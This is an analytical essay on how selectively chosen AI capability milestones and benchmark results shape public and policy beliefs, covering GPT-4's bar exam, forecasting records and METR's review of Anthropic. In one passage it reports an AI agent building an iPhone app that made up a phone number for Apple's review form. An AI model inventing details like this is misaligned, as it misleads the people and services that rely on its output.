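# How selectively chosen capability milestones shape public and policy beliefs about AI

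## What a capability milestone is and what can be learned from one

A capability milestone is a single result, such as a passed exam or a record score, that someone presents as a sign of how far artificial intelligence (AI) has come. One of the best known dates from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, a large language model (a program that can answer questions and write because it has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). In the first paragraph of its launch page, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. In the same paragraph, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

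The bar exam result became the best-known fact about GPT-4. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later critique, calls it perhaps the most widely touted of the model's abilities at launch, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) mentions that it inspired a late-night television joke about robot lawyers advertising for clients. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its developer service in October 2026, so the score doesn't show what AI can do now. The episode is still useful to study because nearly every stage between the test and the public belief is documented.

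### The path from test to belief

Someone chooses the tasks, runs a model on them, grades the answers and picks a number to publish. A journalist or press officer writes a headline, and a reader generalises from it. Errors can enter at any of these stages, and some make the model look less capable than it is.

The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to judge researchers on concrete problems with unseen test data, partly because they had promised far more than they delivered. The choice of tasks still limits what a score can show, because any set of questions is a small sample of those a tester could ask. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues,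 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 12.3% drew their questions only from datasets that were convenient to use. The paper gives the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. The bar exam is also a limited sample of legal work, because it covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and half the marks come from multiple-choice questions, a format that legal work does not use.

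The best-known danger in running a model on a test is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) explains that public test sets get into training data by design or by accident, and a model can then score higher by recalling answers it would not have worked out. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question. It found no overlap for the bar exam and 39% for the LSAT, the law school admission test. Such a search can miss a lightly reworded question. Overlap also does not always inflate a score. GPT-4's LSAT result rose from 163 to 169 when OpenAI left out the flagged questions.

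A model's score also depends heavily on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports that changing the software that operates the model and gives it tools moved scores on one programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, a simpler test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that different prompts and settings had no statistically significant effect, and the developers' published scores matched independent runs. Scores can also be lowered by faults unrelated to the model's ability, since a tester may record a failure when the company hosting the model returns an error or cuts an answer short.

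The format effect is a change in score caused by how a tester asks or grades a question, even when the subject matter stays the same. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching a letter, but grading a legal essay takes judgment. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a set structure, so a model may know the answer but lose the mark because of its layout. To turn a mark into a ranking such as "top 10%", testers must also choose which people to compare the model with. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* put GPT-4 well below the 90th percentile when comparing it with other groups of candidates.

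The headline result is the one number or claim from an evaluation that reaches the public. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists 34 exam results, but the opening paragraph of the launch page mentions only the bar exam. The results varied widely. GPT-4 scored at or above the 99th percentile on the semifinal of a biology olympiad, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature, and below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the site Codeforces. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, another programming site.

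Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others depending on how they came out. OpenAI put GPT-4's poor exam results in the same table as the good ones, so the visible selection was in which example to highlight. That is milder, though most people never open the table. Developers can also be selective about the method used to produce a score. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan points to OpenAI's launch of a later model, GPT-4o. OpenAI highlighted a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, which the model reached when prompted to reason step by step. Under the method OpenAI applied to competing models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

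OpenAI had called the exam "simulated" and the score "around" the top 10%. insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023) left both words out of the title but kept them in the text, while Fortune (2023) kept "simulated" and dropped "around". These omissions are small, but a university press release the next day went much further. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) presented the result as proof that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Illinois Tech employs Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor who co-wrote the bar exam study. Another co-author, Pablo Arredondo, whose company Casetext sold a legal product built on GPT-4, drew on the same experiment when he told Stanford Law School that the model alone was not sufficient for professional use by lawyers.

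The press release presented an exam result as evidence of professional ability. For a human candidate, that inference is fairly safe. Someone who can pass a bar exam can usually also follow a client's instructions and notice that a page is missing, so the examiners need not test for these abilities. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. A reader who makes this assumption also credits the machine with the untested abilities.

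Whether the step is sound depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score by itself supports only a claim about further questions of the same kind, and only if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Wider claims need further assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M(F) of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. If the inference is that GPT-4 can advise a client, the assumptions must include some link between exam questions and clients' problems, and that link needs evidence. Their case study of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled pictures, sets out how scores can support a wider claim, in this case that image classification in general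 has progressed.

Evidence for each link in an argument may still not support the whole argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines a benchmark that shows a model answering legal questions well from supplied text, and a law firm that separately shows its lawyers producing good memos with an AI tool. These findings can both be right even if the benchmark result does not explain the quality of the memos, since the firm tested a different system on different work, with people correcting its output. Reynolds also cites a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (statements the AI has made up) because the tools look up real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

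A benchmark's name may not accurately describe the ability it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Rankings on two benchmarks with the same capability label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no better than rankings on benchmarks with different labels, and in some cases a shared question format mattered more than a shared label. One possible explanation is that many of these benchmarks measure the same broad competence. A high score would then be decent evidence that a model is good in general, but poor evidence that it has the particular ability named in the benchmark's title.

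### Why the weight of a result depends on what else might have been reported

Even if the test is flawless and the headline is accurate, the reader needs to know what the public would have heard if the model had failed.

Suppose a model is either weak or strong, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. A weak model passes any given test with probability 0.1, and a strong one with probability 0.5. The weight of a piece of news is the probability of hearing it if the model is strong, divided by the probability of hearing it if the model is weak. To update the odds that the model is strong, the reader multiplies them by this weight.

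If the developer names one test in advance and the model wins it, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 to 1, and a reader who began at 50% should now think it 83% likely that the model is strong. Now suppose that the developer runs ten independent tests and the public learns only that the model won at least one. A weak model loses all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.349, so it wins at least one with probability 0.651. A strong model wins at least one with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 0.999. The ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, and the reader should move only from 50% to about 61%. The win is still real, but it is much weaker evidence because the developer of a weak model would probably have had a win to announce too.

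What the reader lacks is the denominator, the number of attempts or tests from which the reported successes came, together with the full count of successes. With both in hand the same ten tests become far more informative:

| What the reader learns | Probability if weak | Probability if strong | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win on one test named in advance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% strong |
| At least one win in ten tests | 0.651 | 0.999 | 61% strong |
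| Exactly one win in ten tests | 0.387 | 0.010 | 2% strong |
| Exactly five wins in ten tests | 0.001 | 0.246 | 99% strong |

A headline about a single win is consistent with either of the last two rows. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but real tests seldom are, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on similar ones. The more closely the results are correlated, the less a developer gains by running ten tests, and the closer one reported win comes to its full evidential weight of 5 to 1. The same reasoning applies to a developer who makes many attempts at one test and publishes the best result.

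GPT-4's bar exam falls between a test named in advance and one picked from many. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), by Katz and his colleague Michael Bommarito, found that GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates by about 17% on average on the multiple-choice part. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, Katz then predicted that a language model could well pass that part within 18 months. GPT-4 did so about three months later, and passed the essays as well. This strengthens the result, because the researchers did not choose the exam after finding that GPT-4 could pass it. But OpenAI chose its opening example from 34 results, and nobody outside the company can say whether a narrow fail would have appeared in the same paragraph. Katz attached little importance to the exam itself, telling Wilkins in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters* that it "crystallizes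 what is happening for people".

### Two opposed views

Some critics argue that milestones oversell AI. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no finite collection of tasks can represent a general ability such as understanding language, and that researchers often choose the tasks for convenience. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to treating them as milestones toward general intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, adds that companies test narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities, and that officials are already making poor decisions as a result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that many prominent benchmarks only make AI look increasingly human-like and shut outsiders out of the discussion. It suggests that the motives are economic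 and political, which it calls plausible but does not demonstrate.

The opposing view is that the larger mistake is underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as weaker than the evidence shows, for instance by citing failures of outdated models. Someone who cites GPT-4's errors to show what AI cannot do in December 2026 is describing a product that OpenAI has withdrawn. Moving from the bottom tenth of candidates to near the middle or above it in one generation of models is a large change, whichever comparison group is used. Even Chan, who wrote to warn readers about press releases, accepts that good benchmark results are positive evidence and that a large gap between two models probably reflects a real difference.

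Both sides can accept the arithmetic above and most of the facts about GPT-4. They disagree about how often, and how badly, test results lead to mistaken beliefs. The open questions are whether models still score highly on new questions that cannot have leaked, how much of a score depends on the format or the choice of human comparison group, and how many failures there were for each published success. Other open questions are whether a model that does well on tests also does useful work, and whether the public and officials come to believe too much or too little when they hear of one striking result.

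## The view that milestones make AI look more capable than it is

People who think milestones make AI look more capable than it is give different reasons. Some doubt that early successes are steps toward general intelligence, and some doubt that any set of tasks can represent a general ability. Others object to giving machines exams made for people, or distrust the motives of whoever publishes the results. The AI results of 2026 have weakened some of these reasons much more than others, so it helps to consider them separately.

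### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that early success in a project shows the whole project will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. The argument's premises are that a system can succeed at the early part of a task with methods that will never work for the rest, and that nobody can tell from the early success alone whether a serious obstacle lies ahead.

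If this view is right, early gains should often stall, and forecasts based on them should come true late or never. The early history of AI fits this pattern well. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A review of one of Dreyfus's books in The New York Review of Books agreed that small initial successes had made researchers overconfident.

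Citing the fallacy is a good reply to the first milestone but a poor one to a long run of them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a barrier blocks one of ten stages, with each stage equally likely, and that nothing else would stop the machine. Passing the first stage lowers the chance of a barrier only to 47%, so Bar-Hillel was right that a first step shows little. Passing five stages lowers it to 33%, and passing nine lowers it to 9%.

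Dreyfus went further, holding as late as 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. This is the weakest part of his case, because no milestone short of complete success could count against it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which doubters name a feat, watch AI perform it and then name another. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By September 2026, he thought the time had come.

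Aaronson relies on his memory of what colleagues used to say rather than a record of who said it. A defender of Bar-Hillel can also reply that nobody knows how many stages the path has, or whether success in mathematics is a stage toward anything else.

### A finite test and a general ability

Raji and her co-authors argue that a benchmark can't measure "language understanding" in general because it contains only a limited set of tasks, and that adding more tasks doesn't fix this. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, from which they take their paper's title. Grover visits the museum, which is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Their objection would apply even if AI progress never stalled.

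Critics' best evidence is how researchers chose what to include in benchmarks. The developers of GLUE, a prominent language benchmark of the late 2010s, informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They first dropped those with practical drawbacks, such as licensing problems or complicated formats, and eventually settled on eight or nine tasks, all in English. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, an image benchmark, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company announced that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

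Benchmarks still tend to test what is convenient. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, points out that the standard tests measure how well language models solve mathematics problems and answer difficult science questions, though very few people use them for either. He tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional capabilities. The reasoning he met seemed circular to him, because the lack of interest in such benchmarks makes the capabilities look unimportant, which then reduces interest in building the benchmarks.

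On this view, a model that tops a "general" benchmark should still fail at some ordinary uses of the same ability, and its score should do little to predict which ones. This often happens. But the view goes too far in assuming that no finite set of tasks can represent an open-ended ability. A well-sampled set could, just as a well-sampled poll of a thousand people can represent a country. The problem is that benchmark makers rarely sample their tasks from a defined population. That matters less if many benchmarks measure one broad competence, as the rankings collected by Desai and colleagues suggest they may.

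The argument also applies equally to weak and strong models. Even if it shows that a score doesn't justify a belief about a model's capability, it doesn't show that the belief is too high. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and they describe good benchmarking as closer to surveying a landscape than to winning a contest.

### Exams made for people

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized its exam results in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argues that professional exams are designed to sort people, who need a certain depth of reasoning to answer the questions and later use the same reasoning at work. A language model has been trained on so much text that it has seen questions similar to almost any on an exam, so it can answer with much shallower reasoning.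 Professional exams also reward subject knowledge over practical skill, and language models are strongest in knowledge.

If the argument is right, a model should do worse on new material, such as a recent court decision that a lawyer asks about. Narayanan and Kapoor found an example in programming. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy contest problems from before 5 September of that year but none of those they tried from after 12 September.

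Their other evidence was soon out of date. They cited a business school question on which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had fooled ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, by changing details that would not mislead a person. A reader soon commented that GPT-4 had answered the same question correctly every time. That trial was brief and informal, but it suggests that sensitivity to wording was partly a weakness of one generation of models. They also concede in a footnote that the bar exam was probably new, so memorised questions are less likely to explain the most famous score than the others.

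The claim that a model's reasoning is shallow is harder to test. If the model kept answering new and reworded questions correctly, including on real cases, it would make no practical difference whether its reasoning was shallow. The objection is strongest when it is limited to the claim that passing the exam is weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person.

Mitchell still makes a version of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She suggests borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they cannot assume that their subjects think like adults. A test built around human minds could miss a machine's strengths as easily as its gaps, so her view doesn't imply that AI is weak.

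### Who gains from an impressive milestone

The remaining argument is about the motives of the people who choose the milestones. AI companies decide which of their results to promote, and they profit when the public is impressed. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that company leaders have promised artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most tasks) within a few years. They think these promises may support part of the companies' market value, which would give the companies a strong reason to declare that a system has reached AGI. Governments can also have an interest in milestones. Raji and colleagues note that chess became a stand-in for national technological achievement between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

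One would then expect developers to tune their systems to the tests, publish their best figures and favour fields in which success is easy to demonstrate. The Chinese company Baidu, for example, cheated on ImageNet and used the result in its marketing. *The Benchmark Trap* cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 partly on its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, the two had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The journalist Joseph Howlett says in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs*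 that AI companies have fixated on mathematics as the next way to show that their models can think.

An interest in exaggerating does not make a result false, and nothing in the FrontierMath story shows that o3's score was wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Its examples became known because they were scandals, so they are as selective a sample as the milestones that critics complain about. Only a count across whole model announcements could show how common the practice is. Critics can also have an interest in playing down AI, since one with a newsletter and a book to sell gains from an audience that wants to hear that AI is overrated.

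The argument is weakest when outsiders chose the milestone long before anyone could reach it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people could reasonably ask whether earlier results came from AI solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis, in his account, was the single problem that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and a week earlier forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035. Anthropic's choice of what to publicise can't account for that result, though it can still affect what people hear about how much help the model needed.

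### What the critics say now

The wave of AI results in mathematics challenged all four arguments. In May 2026 The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reasonably asked why, if AI was so close to solving hard mathematics, it wasn't solving many more problems. Within three months, it was solving many more. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that in the last days of July researchers announced that two conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were false, and that OpenAI published ten further results on 1 August.

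Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of AI companies, has not changed his mind about what such results imply. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that the public has misread it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on its library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, which a large community built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which he regards as a feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else.

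Marcus makes the same first-step fallacy argument as Dreyfus, but his version is better because he identifies the obstacle. If he is right, AI should advance quickly where a computer can check the answer and much more slowly elsewhere. Equally fast progress in fields without such a check would show that he is wrong.

Other critics now raise different objections. After AI models took on the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called for proofs that a computer could formally verify and judged that "we aren't quite there, yet". The Riemann proof passed that check. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof must also be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that the AI proofs meet neither requirement. This looks like the moving bar Aaronson complains of, although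 different people set the two standards. Their objection is also a claim about what mathematics is for, so someone who accepts it can still conclude that the machine is extremely capable.

Some sceptics have changed their views. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes how the mathematician Terence Tao went from scepticism to cautious pragmatism. In 2023 he correctly predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026.

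Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted more than Marcus has. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presented this as a change of focus towards AI's medium-term effects, not a retraction. By May 2026, they and their co-authors were arguing in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) that benchmarks can not only overstate AI's capabilities but also understate them, for example when a capable system fails because a website asks it to prove that it is human. They had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The run cost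 about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app.

In a July talk at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the public wrongly takes rising benchmark scores to mean that AI is about to take everyone's job (Narayanan, 2026). He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI to the industrial revolution in scale.

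In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but describe a "growing chasm" between its ability on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

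## The view that milestones are sound signals and doubters understate AI

Many reported failures are never retested in the way Kapoor and his colleagues plan, so people keep quoting them after newer models have stopped failing. Those who think the public underrates AI start from this problem. They also point to forecasts that were too low, scores on very different tests that improve together, and unpublished evidence held by AI companies.

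### Old failures cited as current ones

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that papers written to counter hype often overcorrect and leave readers thinking AI is weaker than it is. Bowman, a researcher at New York University, introduced the word "underclaiming" out of concern about his own field, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

His main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage. They used a simple program to alter the test in ways that fooled the models but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original and 69 on the same altered version, so the weakness was much smaller but remained. Researchers still kept citing the 2017 result without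 mentioning which models had failed, and an award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

To see how common such delays were, Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The gap matters because BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of commonsense reasoning, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Someone who reads widely in this literature sees the latest models' successes beside much older models' flaws, and may conclude that the successes are not real. Bowman accepts that the delay often has good causes, since careful analysis takes time and researchers stay with older models to check that they can reproduce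 earlier findings.

Other failures reveal little because researchers built the test set only from questions that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a set built from its own mistakes, and so could a careful person, since people often disagree about the right answer to questions about language. Bowman calls absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of capability. Like a list of a company's best results, these sets are flawed because someone chose the examples by their outcome.

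Bowman also objects to how researchers use Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. He finds the argument convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but it does not predict how well such a system will translate a letter or answer a question, and researchers have cited it as though it did.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist the system understands nothing, and it may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and the public also can't prepare for more capable systems if experts describe current ones poorly. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the tester set out to trick it. He deliberately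 proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers tend to repeat old successes with each new model and seldom do the same with old failures.

A later case fits his complaint. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. That finding was widely quoted, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that point to a speed-up.

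Bowman's evidence shows that underclaiming happens, but not that it is more common than hype, because he picked most of his examples by hand and ten papers make a small sample. He also says that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the news media, which reach far more people than the academic papers he criticises. Researchers may therefore have been too pessimistic in 2021 while the public was too optimistic.

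### What forecasters expected

If informed people understate AI, forecasters should tend to underestimate its test results, as they did in the early 2020s. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks a year later. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

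A larger exercise followed in 2022, when a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later came about:

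| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Since the Olympiad, AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which gives forecasters further reason to revise their views.

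Still, the four results shouldn't be counted as four separate surprises, because a single unexpected improvement in language models could have produced them all. If they were unrelated, a forecaster who gave each about a 10% chance would have been extremely unlucky to see all four happen. With a shared cause, they could be closer to a single 10% event, which even a very good forecaster should expect to happen one time in ten. Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it might because it used two of the same benchmarks.

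Forecasts of test scores have also improved. In Steinhardt's contest for 2023, the results on MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own predictions, close to the middle of the range he expected. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, which benchmarks don't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact when asked in spring 2026 than they had in summer 2025.

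A person can predict scores correctly and still think they mean little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. The forecaster Eli Lifland expects it much sooner, and the two differ crucially in how far they trust benchmarks as a guide to progress towards it. The forecasting record therefore counts against people who predicted low scores, but it doesn't bear on the objection from Raji and her co-authors, which is about what the scores measure.

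### One common factor behind many tests

The best reply to Raji and her co-authors is that scores on many benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the broad competence suggested by Desai and colleagues' rankings.

Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. A leaked answer sheet or a generous grader on one benchmark has little effect on the index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided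 with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A trend of this kind gives some, but limited, support for believing a single milestone. Suppose that general ability accounts for half of the variation between models on every test, and that the other half has a different cause on each test. One score then explains 50% of the variation in general ability, while an average over ten tests explains 91%. But even knowing a model's general ability exactly would explain only half of the variation on an eleventh test, and knowing just one other score would explain a quarter.

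So the trend is good evidence that models are improving broadly, and it makes a new success less surprising. It is much weaker evidence that a model has the particular ability demonstrated, and selective reporting weakens it further. If a developer in this example publishes the best of ten results, that result will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the score expected from the model's general ability, where the standard deviation measures how widely models' scores on a test are spread. The average of all ten would not have this bias.

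Averaging across tests can't remove an error they share. If developers train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks in general, scores will rise together even when useful ability rises less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and Epoch would like to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Marcus points to the same gap when he says that medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker in mathematics.

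Nobody knows whether ten points at the top of a capability index represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Stretching the top of the scale would leave every model in the same order but could make a steady trend appear to speed up. Claims about which model is better are therefore safer than claims that progress has doubled.

### Evidence that AI companies keep private

Almost everyone outside the AI companies judges progress by the models those companies release. The companies also have stronger models that they use only internally, so what they don't disclose can include strengths as well as weaknesses. The most detailed outside look at such models came when Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's staff interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI in research.

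The public can see METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

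METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. But including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

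A general index can also miss the ability that matters most for the pace of research, as one unreleased model shows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses "Model 2", from the company's August 2026 risk report. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills.

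The public version of the same August report was also more cautious than the private one. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference is small, but here the omission made AI look weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

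Anyone can claim impressive results without showing them, so hidden evidence deserves weight only when someone independent has examined it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

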